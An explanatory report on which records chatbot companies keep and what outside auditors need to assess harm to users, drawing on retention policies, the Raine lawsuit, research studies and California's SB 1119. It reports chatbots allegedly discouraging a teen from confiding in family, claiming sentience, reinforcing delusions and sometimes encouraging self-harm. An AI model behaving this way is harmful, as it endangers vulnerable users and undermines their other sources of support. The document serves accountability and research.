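# What chatbot companies must keep so that outsiders can audit harm to users

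## What chatbots record and what a harm audit asks

Companies that offer chatbots to the public keep records of how people use them, including conversations, times, automatic labels, safety system logs and notes on which software version was running. An outside auditor who wants to know whether a chatbot harms its users depends on these records, because people mostly talk to chatbots alone. But companies delete many of the records on a schedule and never make others.

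Auditing chatbots for harm has become more urgent because people bring their personal troubles to them. According to JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's commission on technology and science, about half of American adults use chatbots, and 14% use them for companionship or emotional support. Character.AI and Replika are designed as companions, while ChatGPT is a general assistant that people also confide in. The commission sees no useful policy distinction between the two kinds of product. It lists delusional spirals, emotional dependence and suicide among the reported harms, but acknowledges that there is little evidence so far that chatbots cause such harms across whole populations. It also criticizes the lack of independent safety testing and incident reporting, which is one reason the evidence is thin.

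People who want better evidence of harm disagree about how much chatbot companies should keep. Some want every user's conversations, linked over time. Others would keep only conversations that show serious risk, or would take measurements and discard the text. The strictest defenders of privacy would keep as little as possible. Understanding the dispute requires knowing what records could be kept and who has them. The company that offers a chatbot to users is the deployer, and the company that trained the underlying model is the model developer. One company may be both.

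### What one message leaves behind

Suppose a 17-year-old writes to a chatbot at 1:40 a.m. She says she can't see the point of going on and that the chatbot is the only one she can tell. The service passes her message to a model, checks it for signs of risk and returns an answer within seconds. Telemetry is everything the company records about the conversation. It comes in layers, and a company can keep some of them and drop the rest.

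The transcript is the full text of what the user and the chatbot wrote. It is the only record in which an auditor can see whether the chatbot's reply was any good. The reply might have given her a helpline number, agreed with her that nobody else would understand, or done both in one paragraph. If it did both, an auditor who saw only a log entry reading "helpline given" would count the reply as a success.

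Metadata are the facts about a conversation other than its text. In her case, they might show that the session began at 11:50 p.m., that it ran to 94 messages, and that the account belongs to someone between 13 and 17. Metadata are cheap to store and reveal much less than the text. An auditor would learn that a teenager had been typing late at night for nearly two hours, but not why.

The records also include labels from classifiers, which are automatic systems that sort text into categories. A classifier might give her message a score of 0.62 for suicidal thoughts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is an estimate and can be wrong. A student who pastes in a soliloquy from *Hamlet* could get the same score, and nobody can check which case it was once the company deletes the transcript.

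A safety event is a logged action by the safety system. If the company has set its threshold at 0.5, the system responds to her score of 0.62 by showing a crisis line, notifying a parent, or queuing the conversation for human review. If the threshold is 0.7, the system does nothing, and an archive made up only of safety events will have no record of her.

The configuration record logs which model, instructions, memory setting and safety thresholds were active at a given time. An auditor who finds a score of 0.62 and no crisis referral needs this record to tell whether the system failed to respond as it should have or the company had decided that 0.62 was too low to act on. These two failings call for different remedies.

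The last kind of record is a linked history, which joins one user's conversations over time under a code that replaces her name. It would show whether this was her first such night or one of many, and whether she has stopped mentioning friends. No single conversation contains that information. A company could link a user's hours and risk scores for a year without storing anything she wrote, but the doubts about what the scores mean would still apply.

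### Dependence and distress

The harms occur over different time scales, so different layers are relevant to each. Emotional dependence means relying on a chatbot for emotional needs in a way that is hard to reduce and crowds out other support. It builds over weeks or months. Distress handling is how the chatbot and its safety system respond when a user shows signs of crisis, and much of it happens within a few minutes.

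Psychologists usually measure dependence by asking people about it. Researchers have adapted the Affective Dependence Scale, a short questionnaire about dependence on other people, for use with chatbots. The Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale is based on addiction research and includes questions about behavior such as failed attempts to cut down. Studies often add the UCLA Loneliness Scale and the Lubben Social Network Scale, because dependence is defined partly by whether a person's other relationships are shrinking.

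A company's logs contain these answers only if someone has asked its users the questions. An auditor who has only telemetry must rely on ambiguous signs, such as longer sessions, later nights and fewer mentions of other people. Someone who spends three hours a day with a chatbot may be dependent on it or may be writing a novel. The Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit organisation that campaigns on the social effects of technology, therefore wants researchers to be able to link transcripts to information such as demographics, health scores and loneliness. This would strengthen any finding about dependence, but it would also combine two very sensitive sets of data about the same person.

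Distress handling is easier to judge from records, if the right ones exist. In the 17-year-old's case, an auditor would want the classifier's score to see whether it caught her message, the transcript to judge whether the reply helped, and at least a short stretch of linked history to see what happened when she came back the next night.

### Controls audits and outcome audits

A controls audit checks whether a company has the required policies and safeguards and follows them. Kelley Drye's *AI Chatbots Face Rising Legal and Legislative Scrutiny* explains that California's companion chatbot statute, SB 243, requires "operators", the state's word for deployers, to remind users under 18 every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. An auditor can use configuration records and event logs to check whether the reminder ran every day of the year on every account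 the company knew to be a minor's, without reading anyone's conversations. Evidence about how users fared can't settle this, because teenagers might have done well even in a month when the reminder was broken.

An outcome audit checks what happened to users, including how often safeguards failed. It would typically measure, for example, how many of the users who told the chatbot last year that they were thinking of suicide got no referral to help. A controls audit can't measure this, because every safeguard on the list may be present and running as designed while the classifier misses a large share of the people it was built to find. The people it misses generate no safety events, so auditors can find them only by examining conversations that the system did not flag. This means the records of ordinary, apparently untroubled users matter to the audit too, which causes most of the trouble over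 record keeping.

In late 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, sent orders to Google, Character.AI, Meta, Snapchat and OpenAI. According to Kelley Drye, the agency asked how the companies test for negative effects after deployment and how they collect, retain and delete user information. Deletion limits this testing because a company cannot measure effects in data it no longer has.

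### What the companies keep today

Current retention policies vary a lot and were not written with auditors in mind. OpenAI keeps ordinary ChatGPT conversations, including archived ones, until the user deletes them, according to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. A deleted chat disappears from the account at once, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days unless the company has already de-identified it and detached it from the account, or must keep it to meet security or legal obligations. Those obligations can include a court order like the one OpenAI received in its dispute with The New York Times. OpenAI may keep temporary chats, which do not appear in the user's history, for up to 30 days for safety purposes. OpenAI sets no separate period there for flagged conversations or its classifiers' scores.

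In *How long do you store my data?*, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, gives the same 30 days for deleted chats. If a user allows the company to train models on their conversations, it may keep them in de-identified form for up to five years. If an automated system flags a chat as violating the usage policy, Anthropic may keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven.

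The seven-year period is of limited use to an auditor because, from the third year on, there may be a score but no conversation to check it against. The longer retention periods also begin only when a chat is flagged for breaching the usage policy. A frightened teenager's message may not be flagged, in which case those periods never begin. The de-identified chats in the five-year training store are useful for judging single replies, but they help an auditor study dependence only if a code still links one person's chats. Anthropic does not specify whether one does.

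Google deletes activity in its Gemini apps after 18 months by default, and users can choose a shorter or longer period or turn off saving, according to Google's *Gemini* safety page. Even with saving off, Google keeps chats for 72 hours, which it has said it needs to run the service and keep it secure, according to HotHardware's *Google Responds To Privacy Concern Backlash About Gemini AI Data Collection*. Terms.Law, a legal information site, reports that Google keeps chats seen by human reviewers for up to three years, disconnected from the account, even if the user deletes their activity. An auditor therefore could not trace the conversations Google keeps longest back to a user's history.

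Of the four, Character.AI has the least clear retention rules. ConductAtlas' *Data Retention Policy*, a third-party summary of the company's privacy terms, finds no maximum retention period, which would let Character.AI keep conversations indefinitely or delete them at any time. The company ended open-ended chat for under-18s in November 2025. By Terms.Law's reading, it applies the same retention rules to teenagers' data as to everyone else's unless regional law adds protection.

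The companies still have plenty of conversations. Six leading American developers feed what users type back into their models, according to Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025). But the companies choose which data to keep, and for how long, to suit their own purposes, and users' deletions then leave gaps in what remains. These gaps are unlikely to be random. Someone ashamed of what they wrote during a crisis has more reason to delete it than someone who asked for a soup recipe, and an audit that starts three months later would miss the deleted conversation.

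### When the app and the model belong to different companies

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run chatbots on models they trained themselves, but many smaller companies use models trained by others. A companion app, for example, may rent a developer's model and connect to it through a software interface called an API. Each time a user writes, the app's server sends the model a request containing the app's instructions, some stored facts about the user, the recent conversation and the new message. The model returns a reply, which the app displays.

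In this arrangement, neither company has all the information. The app's operator knows who the user is, roughly how old she is and when she last visited, and it decides whether to show a helpline. The developer receives the text under the app's account rather than the user's, so thousands of users can look like one customer. The developer may run its own classifiers on the traffic without sharing the scores. It also knows exactly which version of the model answered, which the operator may know only by a product name.

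The app company and the developer could each leave record-keeping to the other. The app company might store only the last few messages, enough to keep the conversation going, and assume that the developer logs everything for safety. The developer might regard the text as its customer's property, delete it quickly, and assume that the customer has kept what it needs. If a user came to harm, each company would refer the auditor to the other. Even if both had kept something, the auditor could match the app's user codes to the developer's request logs only if the two companies had stored a common identifier at the time.

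The periods that Anthropic gives for keeping flagged chats and safety scores cover its consumer products, and business and API customers have separate terms. A parent who reads that Claude's safety scores may be kept for seven years cannot assume that the same holds for a companion app built on Claude. OpenAI also treats business customers differently. It does not train on their data by default, and in its workspace products the customer's own retention policy can determine when chats are deleted. SB 243 does not by itself solve the problem, because its duties fall on whoever makes the companion chatbot available to users in California. Here that is the app's operator, which may never have seen the developer's scores.

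### What the records showed in the Raine case

The fullest public example of such records comes from a lawsuit. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old high school student in California, died by suicide on April 11, 2025, after about seven months of regular ChatGPT use. His parents sued OpenAI that August, and a California law is now named after him. OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, so the complications just described don't arise. The account below comes mostly from the parents' side, in Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, and OpenAI contests the allegations.

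Raine began in September 2024 with questions about geometry and chemistry. By late autumn he was writing about loneliness and numbness. By March 2025, his parents' lawyers allege, he was spending an average of 3.7 hours a day with the chatbot, often past two in the morning, and 67% of his conversations touched on mental health. They also allege that ChatGPT's memory feature had stored his age and the fact that he called the chatbot his "primary lifeline". This is close to a textbook description of dependence, but an auditor would need a linked history of his conversations to see it, because those from September alone would show a boy asking for help with homework.

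The lawyers also allege in the complaint, as they did in the original *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, that Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, about six times as often. A count of mentions does not separate a reply that urged him to call a crisis line from one that discussed his plans. In its answer to the court, which Insurance Journal (2025) reported, OpenAI said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times in the same chat history. It also said that he had described risk factors going back years before he used the product, and that a full reading of the chats showed that ChatGPT did not cause his death. The Washington Post analysed the account data after the family's lawyers shared them, and counted 74 warnings against suicide, according to Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT*.

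The counts of 74 and "more than 100" may both be right, because a warning against suicide is narrower than a suggestion to talk to somebody. Without the transcripts, an auditor cannot recount under a single definition and has to accept one side's total. A controls audit and a harm audit could also reach very different conclusions about the same history. A controls auditor who saw 100 referrals might well conclude that the referral safeguard worked, even though, on the parents' account, the chatbot also discouraged their son from letting his family see how bad things were.

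The internal labels matter most for record keeping. According to Edelson PC, OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm, of which 181 scored above 50% and 23 above 90%. A company that kept only messages scoring above 90% would have kept about one in sixteen of those flagged. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April, which no single score would show. His last photograph, which showed preparations for his death, scored 0%. If that figure is right, a rule that saved only high-scoring items would have discarded the most important item in the file.

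The lawyers present the scores as what OpenAI's systems recorded at the time, but in the paragraphs that list them they do not explain how they got them. OpenAI offers its moderation classifier to outside developers, so someone could have run the saved conversations through it later. Scores computed that way, perhaps with a newer version, would not show what the company's systems registered that night. A dated log of scores and configurations would quickly settle where the scores came from.

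The same log would help with another of the parents' claims. They allege that OpenAI loosened ChatGPT's instructions on suicide twice, in May 2024 and on February 12, 2025, and that Raine's use then climbed from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. The timing suggests a link, but his use was already growing, and an auditor cannot tell from one user's history what would have happened under the old instructions. To investigate that, the auditor would need to know exactly which instructions were in effect on which days, and how other users' conversations changed when the instructions did.

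The public has seen only parts of the transcripts. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) objects that the original complaint used selective portions of the chats, and says the company filed the transcripts under seal. OpenAI added in December 2025 that the family had chosen to keep only a select portion sealed. The suit is now one of many, and in August 2026 a judge approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs in the coordinated cases, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The families were still pressing their claims in December. In one of the cases, a father from Lebanon told the reporter of KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* that he had counted 32 uses of the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in three of his late son's sessions.

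Raine's parents learned what he had been writing because they searched his devices after he died and found the conversations still there. Under OpenAI's current published retention rules, the company would ordinarily have deleted its copies within 30 days if he had used temporary chats or deleted each conversation when he finished it. His parents filed their suit four and a half months after his death.

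## The case for keeping full conversation histories linked over time

The Center for Humane Technology, which was an expert consultant to the Raine family's lawyers, thinks the public should not have to rely on the kind of luck that preserved Adam's conversations. It argues that "we shouldn't need a teen suicide, a grieving family, and a lawsuit" to find out how chatbots affect people. It wants researchers to have at least transcripts, preferably with all of each anonymized user's sessions linked.

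The case for linked histories rests on three claims. Dependence builds over weeks, so a record of one evening can't show it. A conversation can look harmless by itself and still belong to a harmful pattern. And psychologists can't count a new kind of harm until somebody has read enough conversations to recognize it. The center complains that missing data keeps it from studying "entirely new types of harms that haven't even been named yet." If all three claims are true, auditors need the text of conversations and a code linking each person's conversations. The first two claims support only the code, since linked session times or risk scores might be enough to reveal a pattern. The need for text rests mostly on the claim about new harms.

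Researchers at Data & Society, an institute that studies the social effects of technology, take a similar position to the center's but ask for less. Oduro (2026), in *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, calls on American states to require "audit trails that document detected risks and system responses," along with documentation of model changes and a way for independent researchers to assess chatbots. Such a log would again leave out the users whom the classifier missed. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, go further. They want researchers and oversight bodies to have access to user interaction data, because a reply can be "acceptable in isolation while still contributing to a harmful pattern over time." But they want the duty to preserve records to be "strictly scoped," so that it does not expand surveillance of intimate conversations.

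### Evidence that dependence builds over weeks

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which researchers at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine conditions, which combined three versions of the chatbot (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended). They used questionnaires to measure loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and compulsive use.

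Random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, so later differences between them should come from the condition or from chance. At the same amount of daily use, people who spoke to the engaging voice ended the month less dependent than people who typed (a coefficient of −0.11, on a scale from 1 to 5). The neutral voice had a smaller advantage (−0.07). People who discussed personal topics ended up slightly lonelier than people who picked their own topics, but slightly less dependent (−0.06). These effects are small, and the advantages of voice faded among the heaviest users.

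The results for time spent with the chatbot were more worrying, but the evidence for a causal effect is weaker. Across all the conditions, participants who used it more each day ended the month lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. The average was 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged almost 28. But participants chose how long to use it, so someone who was already having a bad month might well have stayed longer.

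Even the comparisons between conditions may be biased. The voice groups talked for longer than the text group, so the researchers adjusted for daily time. But adjusting for something the assignment changed can bring back some of the differences that randomization was meant to remove. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one makes people dependent. Dependence scores were low after the first week, averaging 1.45 out of 5, and strongly predicted final scores. Much of the difference between people may therefore have existed by day seven, which would be surprising if dependence mostly built up later.

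*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence of gradual change from the same trial. At the start and the end, participants said whether they would rather talk to a human or an AI about personal issues. Among those who spent the month on personal topics, preference for humans fell by 10.3% and preference for AI rose by 11.6%. Among those who picked their own topics, the changes were 5.4% and 9.5%, while the non-personal group hardly changed. Participants did not choose their groups, so these differences are hard to attribute to who they were. But stated preferences may not match behavior. It's also odd that the group whose preference for humans fell most scored lower on dependence than the group that picked its own topics. An auditor would rank the conditions differently depending on which measure counted as dependence.

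*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes a smaller, 21-day experiment in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. Four weeks after the experiment ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion.

Three or four weeks may be too short. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. The most intensive chatbot users at the start were still more intensive users at the second survey, and they also used chatbots more for companionship and told them more about themselves. People who kept up this kind of use reported lower well-being. But the indirect association between early use and well-being,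 through continued use, was tiny (−0.02 to −0.03 in standardized units), and nearly two-thirds of the original participants were missing from the second survey.

Interviews give a better idea of how the process feels. Vecchione and colleagues interviewed 18 Americans who already used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support, and eight of them kept a diary for four weeks. Most had first used chatbots for emails, schoolwork or planning, then drifted toward personal matters. "I don't think I actually realized it was happening," said one. A man who had developed a romantic relationship with a chatbot persona noticed what he called a little bit of withdrawal when he cut back. Because the researchers recruited people who already confided in chatbots, the interviews can't show how common such experiences are. But they suggest that auditors need a history that goes back to the emails and schoolwork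 to see the drift.

So dependence probably builds over weeks or months in some people. None of these studies shows how many, and an average over all users could easily hide them.

### Conversations that look harmless alone

Some of the evidence that single conversations mislead comes from OpenAI, which acknowledges in *Our commitment to community safety* that a message may seem harmless when the pattern across several conversations is concerning. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes the company's response, in which a model writes "safety summaries," short factual notes about earlier signs of danger that ChatGPT can use in later conversations. In OpenAI's internal tests on scenarios spanning several conversations, its updates improved safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others.

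Short notes were enough to improve the chatbot's replies, which is good evidence for linking conversations but weakens the case for keeping full transcripts. The notes would still be a poor substitute for transcripts in an audit of dependence, because OpenAI writes them only for rare, high-risk situations and keeps them for a limited time.

A chatbot's behavior can also change over weeks in ways that no single conversation reveals. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) re-analysed 386 transcripts from *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025). In that earlier study, 110 people talked once a week for four weeks to a chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and remembered earlier sessions. The re-analysis sorted each user message into one of five categories, such as internal distress or a request for help, and each reply into one of seven, such as advice, a follow-up question,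 or a combined category for pushback, boundary-setting and referral to outside help. It then estimated, separately for each week, how likely the chatbot was to give each kind of reply to each kind of message.

When users expressed internal distress, the probability that the chatbot asked a follow-up question fell by 0.083 a week, or about 25 percentage points between week 1 and week 4. When the distress had an outside cause, it fell by 0.065 a week, or about 20 points. Replies to internal distress also became more likely to challenge what the user had said, set a boundary or make a referral, by 0.037 a week. Boundary-setting accounted for 55% of that increase, referrals for 37% and challenges for 8%.

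Suppose a user writes in week 1 that she feels worthless, and the chatbot asks what happened. In week 4 she writes the same thing, and the chatbot suggests that she talk to a counselor. An auditor who read only the later conversation would see a sensible referral and have no reason to wonder why the chatbot had stopped asking what happened.

The drift does not seem to come from the users. The mix of their messages barely changed from week to week, and the decline in questions persisted when Chu and colleagues held that mix fixed. Independent labels from a second AI model showed the same trend. The meaning of the drift is less clear. The researchers interpret it as a gradual disengagement from people in distress, but a chatbot that remembers earlier sessions has less need to ask, and many clinicians would welcome a referral. The researchers did not test whether users fared worse as the questions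 declined.

It also covers only one model. The researchers had transcripts from Replika and Character.AI too, but no four-week series from either, so whether companion apps drift the same way is unknown. By May 2026 ChatGPT's default model was GPT-5.5 Instant, and an auditor can learn little about its behavior from GPT-4.1 or the GPT-4o that Fang and colleagues tested. Findings about drift go out of date with each new model, which is a reason to keep records continuously and not only for the length of one study.

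### Why somebody has to read the text

Once Chu and colleagues had the week of each conversation and a category for each message, they could estimate the drift without the text. But they needed the text to draw up the categories, which they did by reading and coding 1,000 turns of conversation over ten rounds, merging and splitting categories as they went.

The Stanford-led study *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis et al., 2026) collected the logs of 19 people who had come to serious harm while using chatbots. The logs came from a support group, journalists and an online survey, and contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Many of these users came to believe that the chatbot was conscious, or that they had made a great scientific discovery with its help. One died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

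The researchers had some clinical scales for psychosis, but little earlier work on delusions that develop in conversation with a machine. In the first pass, five of them read samples of the logs and the three complete logs they had at the time. They noted recurring themes, refined them with a psychiatrist on the team and cut a list of 53 codes to 28. They also found behavior that few people would have thought to look for, and that a classifier trained to find suicidal language would have missed. Some users wrote ritual messages and pasted them into one new conversation after another, to bring back the chatbot personality they believed they had awakened.

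The researchers then used a language model to apply the 28 codes to every message. The model marked 15.5% of the users' messages as showing delusional thinking and 21.2% of the chatbots' messages as claiming or hinting at sentience. Conversations went on for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after one without it. The researchers checked by hand every message that the model had marked as suicidal and confirmed 69. In these cases, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help 56.4% of the time and encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9% of the time.

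The logs also support linking each user's conversations. Half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average participant had about 250 conversations. A reader who opened one at random might have found only a short, odd exchange about physics.

Somebody had to read real conversations at length before anyone could measure delusional spirals. The amount of reading was modest, though, since the researchers drew their initial themes from three complete histories and samples from the others. This evidence doesn't show how common the spirals are, because the researchers chose people who reported harm, and donated logs have biases of their own.

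After that, auditors can do much of their analysis with labels instead of the full text. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, returned to the same users' logs and modeled how delusions spread between user and chatbot, using only the order of the messages and a yes-or-no label on each. They suggest that auditors could study over-attachment in the same way and expose less of the text. But human raters rejected about a third of the user messages that the language model had labeled delusional, which nobody could have discovered from the labels alone.

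### What complete histories leave out

To find out whether chatbots contribute to users' delusions or only repeat them, Mehta and colleagues compared a statistical model in which influence runs only from the user to the chatbot with one in which it runs both ways. The two-way model fitted the logs much better. A user's delusional message had a strong effect on the chatbot's replies, but half of that effect was gone within half a turn. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer. The chatbot's consistency with its own earlier statements did the most to keep a delusion going.

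These findings show only what predicts what. If a chatbot's delusional replies improve predictions of the user's next messages beyond what the user's own earlier messages allow, statisticians say the replies "Granger-cause" the messages. The name is misleading, because something else could cause both. A man who has stopped sleeping might write stranger messages every night and draw stranger replies, and the replies would then help predict his messages even if they had no effect on him. An experiment could settle whether the replies have an effect, but it would have to induce delusions in people, and the researchers rightly rule that out.

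It is similarly hard to tell what causes dependence on chatbots. Heavy use might make people lonely, lonely people might turn to chatbots, or a divorce might cause both. In all three cases the logs would show longer sessions and sadder messages, so a company could keep every word for a year and still not know which had happened.

Harm is hard to audit partly because the relevant events happen away from the chatbot. In the year-long survey by Zhang and colleagues, the link between heavy chatbot use and lower well-being was explained mainly by less time spent with other people in person. Once the researchers accounted for that time, the remaining link was not statistically significant. Chatbot companies have no record of how much time their users spend with other people.

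Heavy use can also be a response to losing other help. Several people whom Vecchione and colleagues interviewed had gone without therapy because of its cost, gaps in insurance or a move. One could not pay $200, or even an online therapy service's reduced rate. Such a person's logs would show growing reliance on a chatbot, and an auditor might blame the chatbot for isolation that began before the person used it. If the person used chatbots from two companies, each company would have only part of the history.

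The logs also end when people leave. In the second survey by Zhang and colleagues, 108 of the 439 people had stopped using Character.AI, but the researchers could still ask them how they were. The company's own records would show an inactive account whether the user had recovered or was in hospital.

To tell these explanations apart, researchers need information collected on a fixed schedule, whether or not the person is chatting. They could ask a group of users about loneliness, sleep and contact with other people before heavy use begins and every few months afterwards, and use a code to link the answers to each person's chat logs. Then they could compare people who started out equally lonely. If those who went on to use the chatbot heavily became lonelier than the rest, the evidence that the chatbot contributed would be stronger. If loneliness rose before use did, the person's circumstances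 would be the more likely explanation. Health records would add events that people forget or prefer not to report, such as a new diagnosis or a hospital stay.

An event that nobody measured could still mislead the researchers, which is why random assignment is valuable. A company could, for example, turn off the memory feature for a random half of a group of consenting users and compare the two halves' survey answers. Linked histories would then help explain any difference, because researchers could see how the conversations had diverged.

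An auditor checking how a chatbot handles distress needs much less evidence about cause, because a chatbot that ignores a suicidal message has failed the user whatever caused her despair. Cause matters mainly for dependence, which is the harm that linked histories are supposed to reveal.

### Everyone's history or a sample

The obvious objection to the center's proposal is that it is disproportionate. Emotional support accounts for only about 3% of interactions on ChatGPT and Claude, according to Shi and colleagues, and serious harm for far less. Keeping everyone's history would mean storing a vast amount of intimate writing to study a small part of it, and linking each person's conversations would make any leak or subpoena more revealing. A company can't avoid this by keeping only the emotional conversations, because if people gradually start confiding in a chatbot while using it for other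 things, the routine conversations are part of the pattern too.

A better reply is that auditors can work from a sample of users. The studies described above covered 19, 110, 439 and 981 people. The Center for Humane Technology itself points to UK Biobank, which follows the health of half a million volunteers and lets approved researchers study the data. A similar project for chatbots could select users at random, ask for their consent, keep their full linked histories and survey them regularly. If 5% of users showed signs of dependence, a sample of 10,000 would let an auditor estimate that share to within about half a percentage point.

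The sample would have to be drawn by user rather than by conversation. The average participant in the study of delusional spirals had about 250 conversations, so a random 1% of all conversations would include two or three of theirs, months apart. Sampling 1% of users instead would capture either that person's whole history or none of it.

Somebody other than the company should draw the sample before anyone knows who will come to harm, because some of the histories will be gone by the time the harm is known. Consent is a harder problem, because users who agree to take part may differ from those who refuse. Parents would probably have to agree on behalf of teenagers, and a teenager who confides in a chatbot because he can't talk to his parents may be among the least likely to be in the sample.

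Sampling also works much better for dependence than for rare disasters. If a harm affects one user in 10,000, a random sample of 10,000 users would include about one case, which is too few to learn much from. If OpenAI had kept the full histories of a random one in every thousand users, there would have been a 99.9% chance that Adam Raine's was not included.

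## The case for keeping only conversations that show serious risk

A company could keep conversations that show a serious risk to the user and delete the rest on its usual schedule. This rule might have preserved Adam Raine's conversations, which a small random sample would probably have missed. An outside auditor would then check that the company has the right safeguards and follows them, mostly without reading anybody's chats.

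This approach is appealing because the company would have to keep very little. Suppose an app has a million teenage users who each have 100 conversations a year, and one user in a thousand has ten conversations that show serious risk. The company would keep 10,000 conversations out of 100 million. A hacker would find far less to steal, and a grieving family would still have the conversations it most needed. However, auditors could learn little about dependence from the archive.

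California has put a version of this idea into law. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on September 10, 2026. It had passed the state Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *A Victory for Children*. The law applies to companion chatbots, which it defines by what they can do, not by how companies market them. In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) of the law firm ZwillGen therefore expect the law to cover some general assistants too. The full text is in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026).

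### What sets off the duty to preserve

The preservation duty is in section 21812.5, which starts to apply on July 1, 2027. When an operator determines that there is "a credible and imminent threat" that a child will attempt suicide or self-harm, it must notify the parent, give the child a quick way to reach a crisis line such as 988, or do both. Notifying the parent is an option if the child's account is linked to a parent's and the notice would not put the child in serious danger. An operator that notifies the parent must also preserve records.

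An operator that offers only the crisis line probably has no such duty, because the section refers to an operator that "has provided notice." A court could read those words more broadly, but a button that dials 988 is not obviously a notice. The text lets operators choose between alerting a parent and offering the crisis line, as Eichen and Leong describe. Some accounts miss this choice, including *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026), which reported that operators will have to alert parents.

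The choice matters most for children whose accounts aren't linked to a parent's, because the crisis line is then the only option. If the account of the 17-year-old who wrote at 1:40 a.m. that she couldn't see the point of going on had no such link, the company could show her the 988 button, comply with the crisis protocol and delete the conversation on schedule. The referral would be included in the yearly count that SB 243 requires, but nobody could check whether the rest of the reply had helped her. The company would not have to choose at all if it decided that the threat was not imminent.

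The duty also begins when an operator knows that a child has "died or engaged in serious self-harm based on the child user's conversations." The words "based on" could mean that the operator learned of the harm from the conversations, in which case a letter from the parents might not count. They could also mean that the conversations led to the harm, which companies tend to deny. OpenAI told the court that ChatGPT did not cause Raine's death, and a company in that position could argue that it never knew of a death that triggered the duty. Lawmakers presumably wanted neither result. They also required operators to set up a public channel for reporting incidents, so parents and teachers will at least be able to tell the company what happened.

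### What the company must keep, and for how long

Once the duty begins, the operator must act "as soon as practicable." It must notify a parent, if it can and has not already done so, and preserve any record of a conversation with the child "that indicates serious self-harm or risk of self-harm." This seems to include conversations from before the one that triggered the duty. If a child was in danger in April, the company would also have to keep a January conversation that showed a risk of self-harm, if it still had the record.

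The law does not require the company to recover chats it has already deleted, so any that Raine had erased more than a month earlier would have been lost. The company would also not have to keep his questions about geometry or the lonely late-night conversations in which he did not mention harming himself. An auditor would see the crisis but not how he came to rely on the chatbot.

The operator decides which conversations indicate risk, and at this scale it will probably use a classifier. It helps that the law covers whole conversations rather than single messages, so an operator that preserved only high-scoring messages would be reading it too narrowly. For example, the operator would have to keep the photograph that reportedly scored 0% for self-harm if anything else in the same conversation showed the danger.

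The records must be in "usable and exportable form," which the law does not define. A sensible reading is that someone outside the company must be able to open the file and follow what both sides wrote, so a risk score alone would not be enough. The section gives nobody a right to receive the export; it only preserves parents' existing right to request a child's personal information under California's privacy law.

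The operator must keep the records for at least three years, and the law sets no maximum. A conversation preserved on the day the duty takes effect would have to be kept until July 2030. Since audits are due every two years, most preserved conversations at an audited company should still exist when an auditor arrives.

The operator may not delete an account while it is associated with a preserved record. This should make it easier to connect the record to the right child, and it stops a company from closing the account of a user who has become a legal risk. But a teenager who has recovered and wants the account deleted may have to wait three years. The rule doesn't cover everything in the account, so the operator could still delete the child's other conversations.

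The penalties for breaking these rules are modest. A child who suffers actual harm can sue over failures in the crisis protocol, the default settings or the measures against harmful replies, but not over the preservation duty in section 21812.5. Only public prosecutors can enforce that duty, with civil penalties of up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. Those penalties might be small compared with what a company could lose in a wrongful-death suit. Courts can separately punish the destruction of evidence, but usually only once a lawsuit is under way or expected.

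### An audit of safeguards

Section 21814 requires operators to hire outside auditors. The law defines the audit as an assessment of the "internal controls, processes, and systems" that an operator needs to comply, so it is a controls audit. An auditor could check, for instance, that the chatbot stops a child's session after an hour by default, as the law requires, and that its memory of earlier conversations is off. The auditor could also confirm that the company preserved a conversation for each notice sent to parents. This would usefully test compliance with section 21812.5, but it would not reveal children whom the company failed to notice.

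The first audit is due by January 1, 2029, or before the chatbot's public launch if that comes later. Further audits are due every two years and before any substantial modification that the operator's risk assessment shows would increase the danger to children. A chatbot launched in 2030 would have its first audit before it had any public users, so that audit could not examine outcomes.

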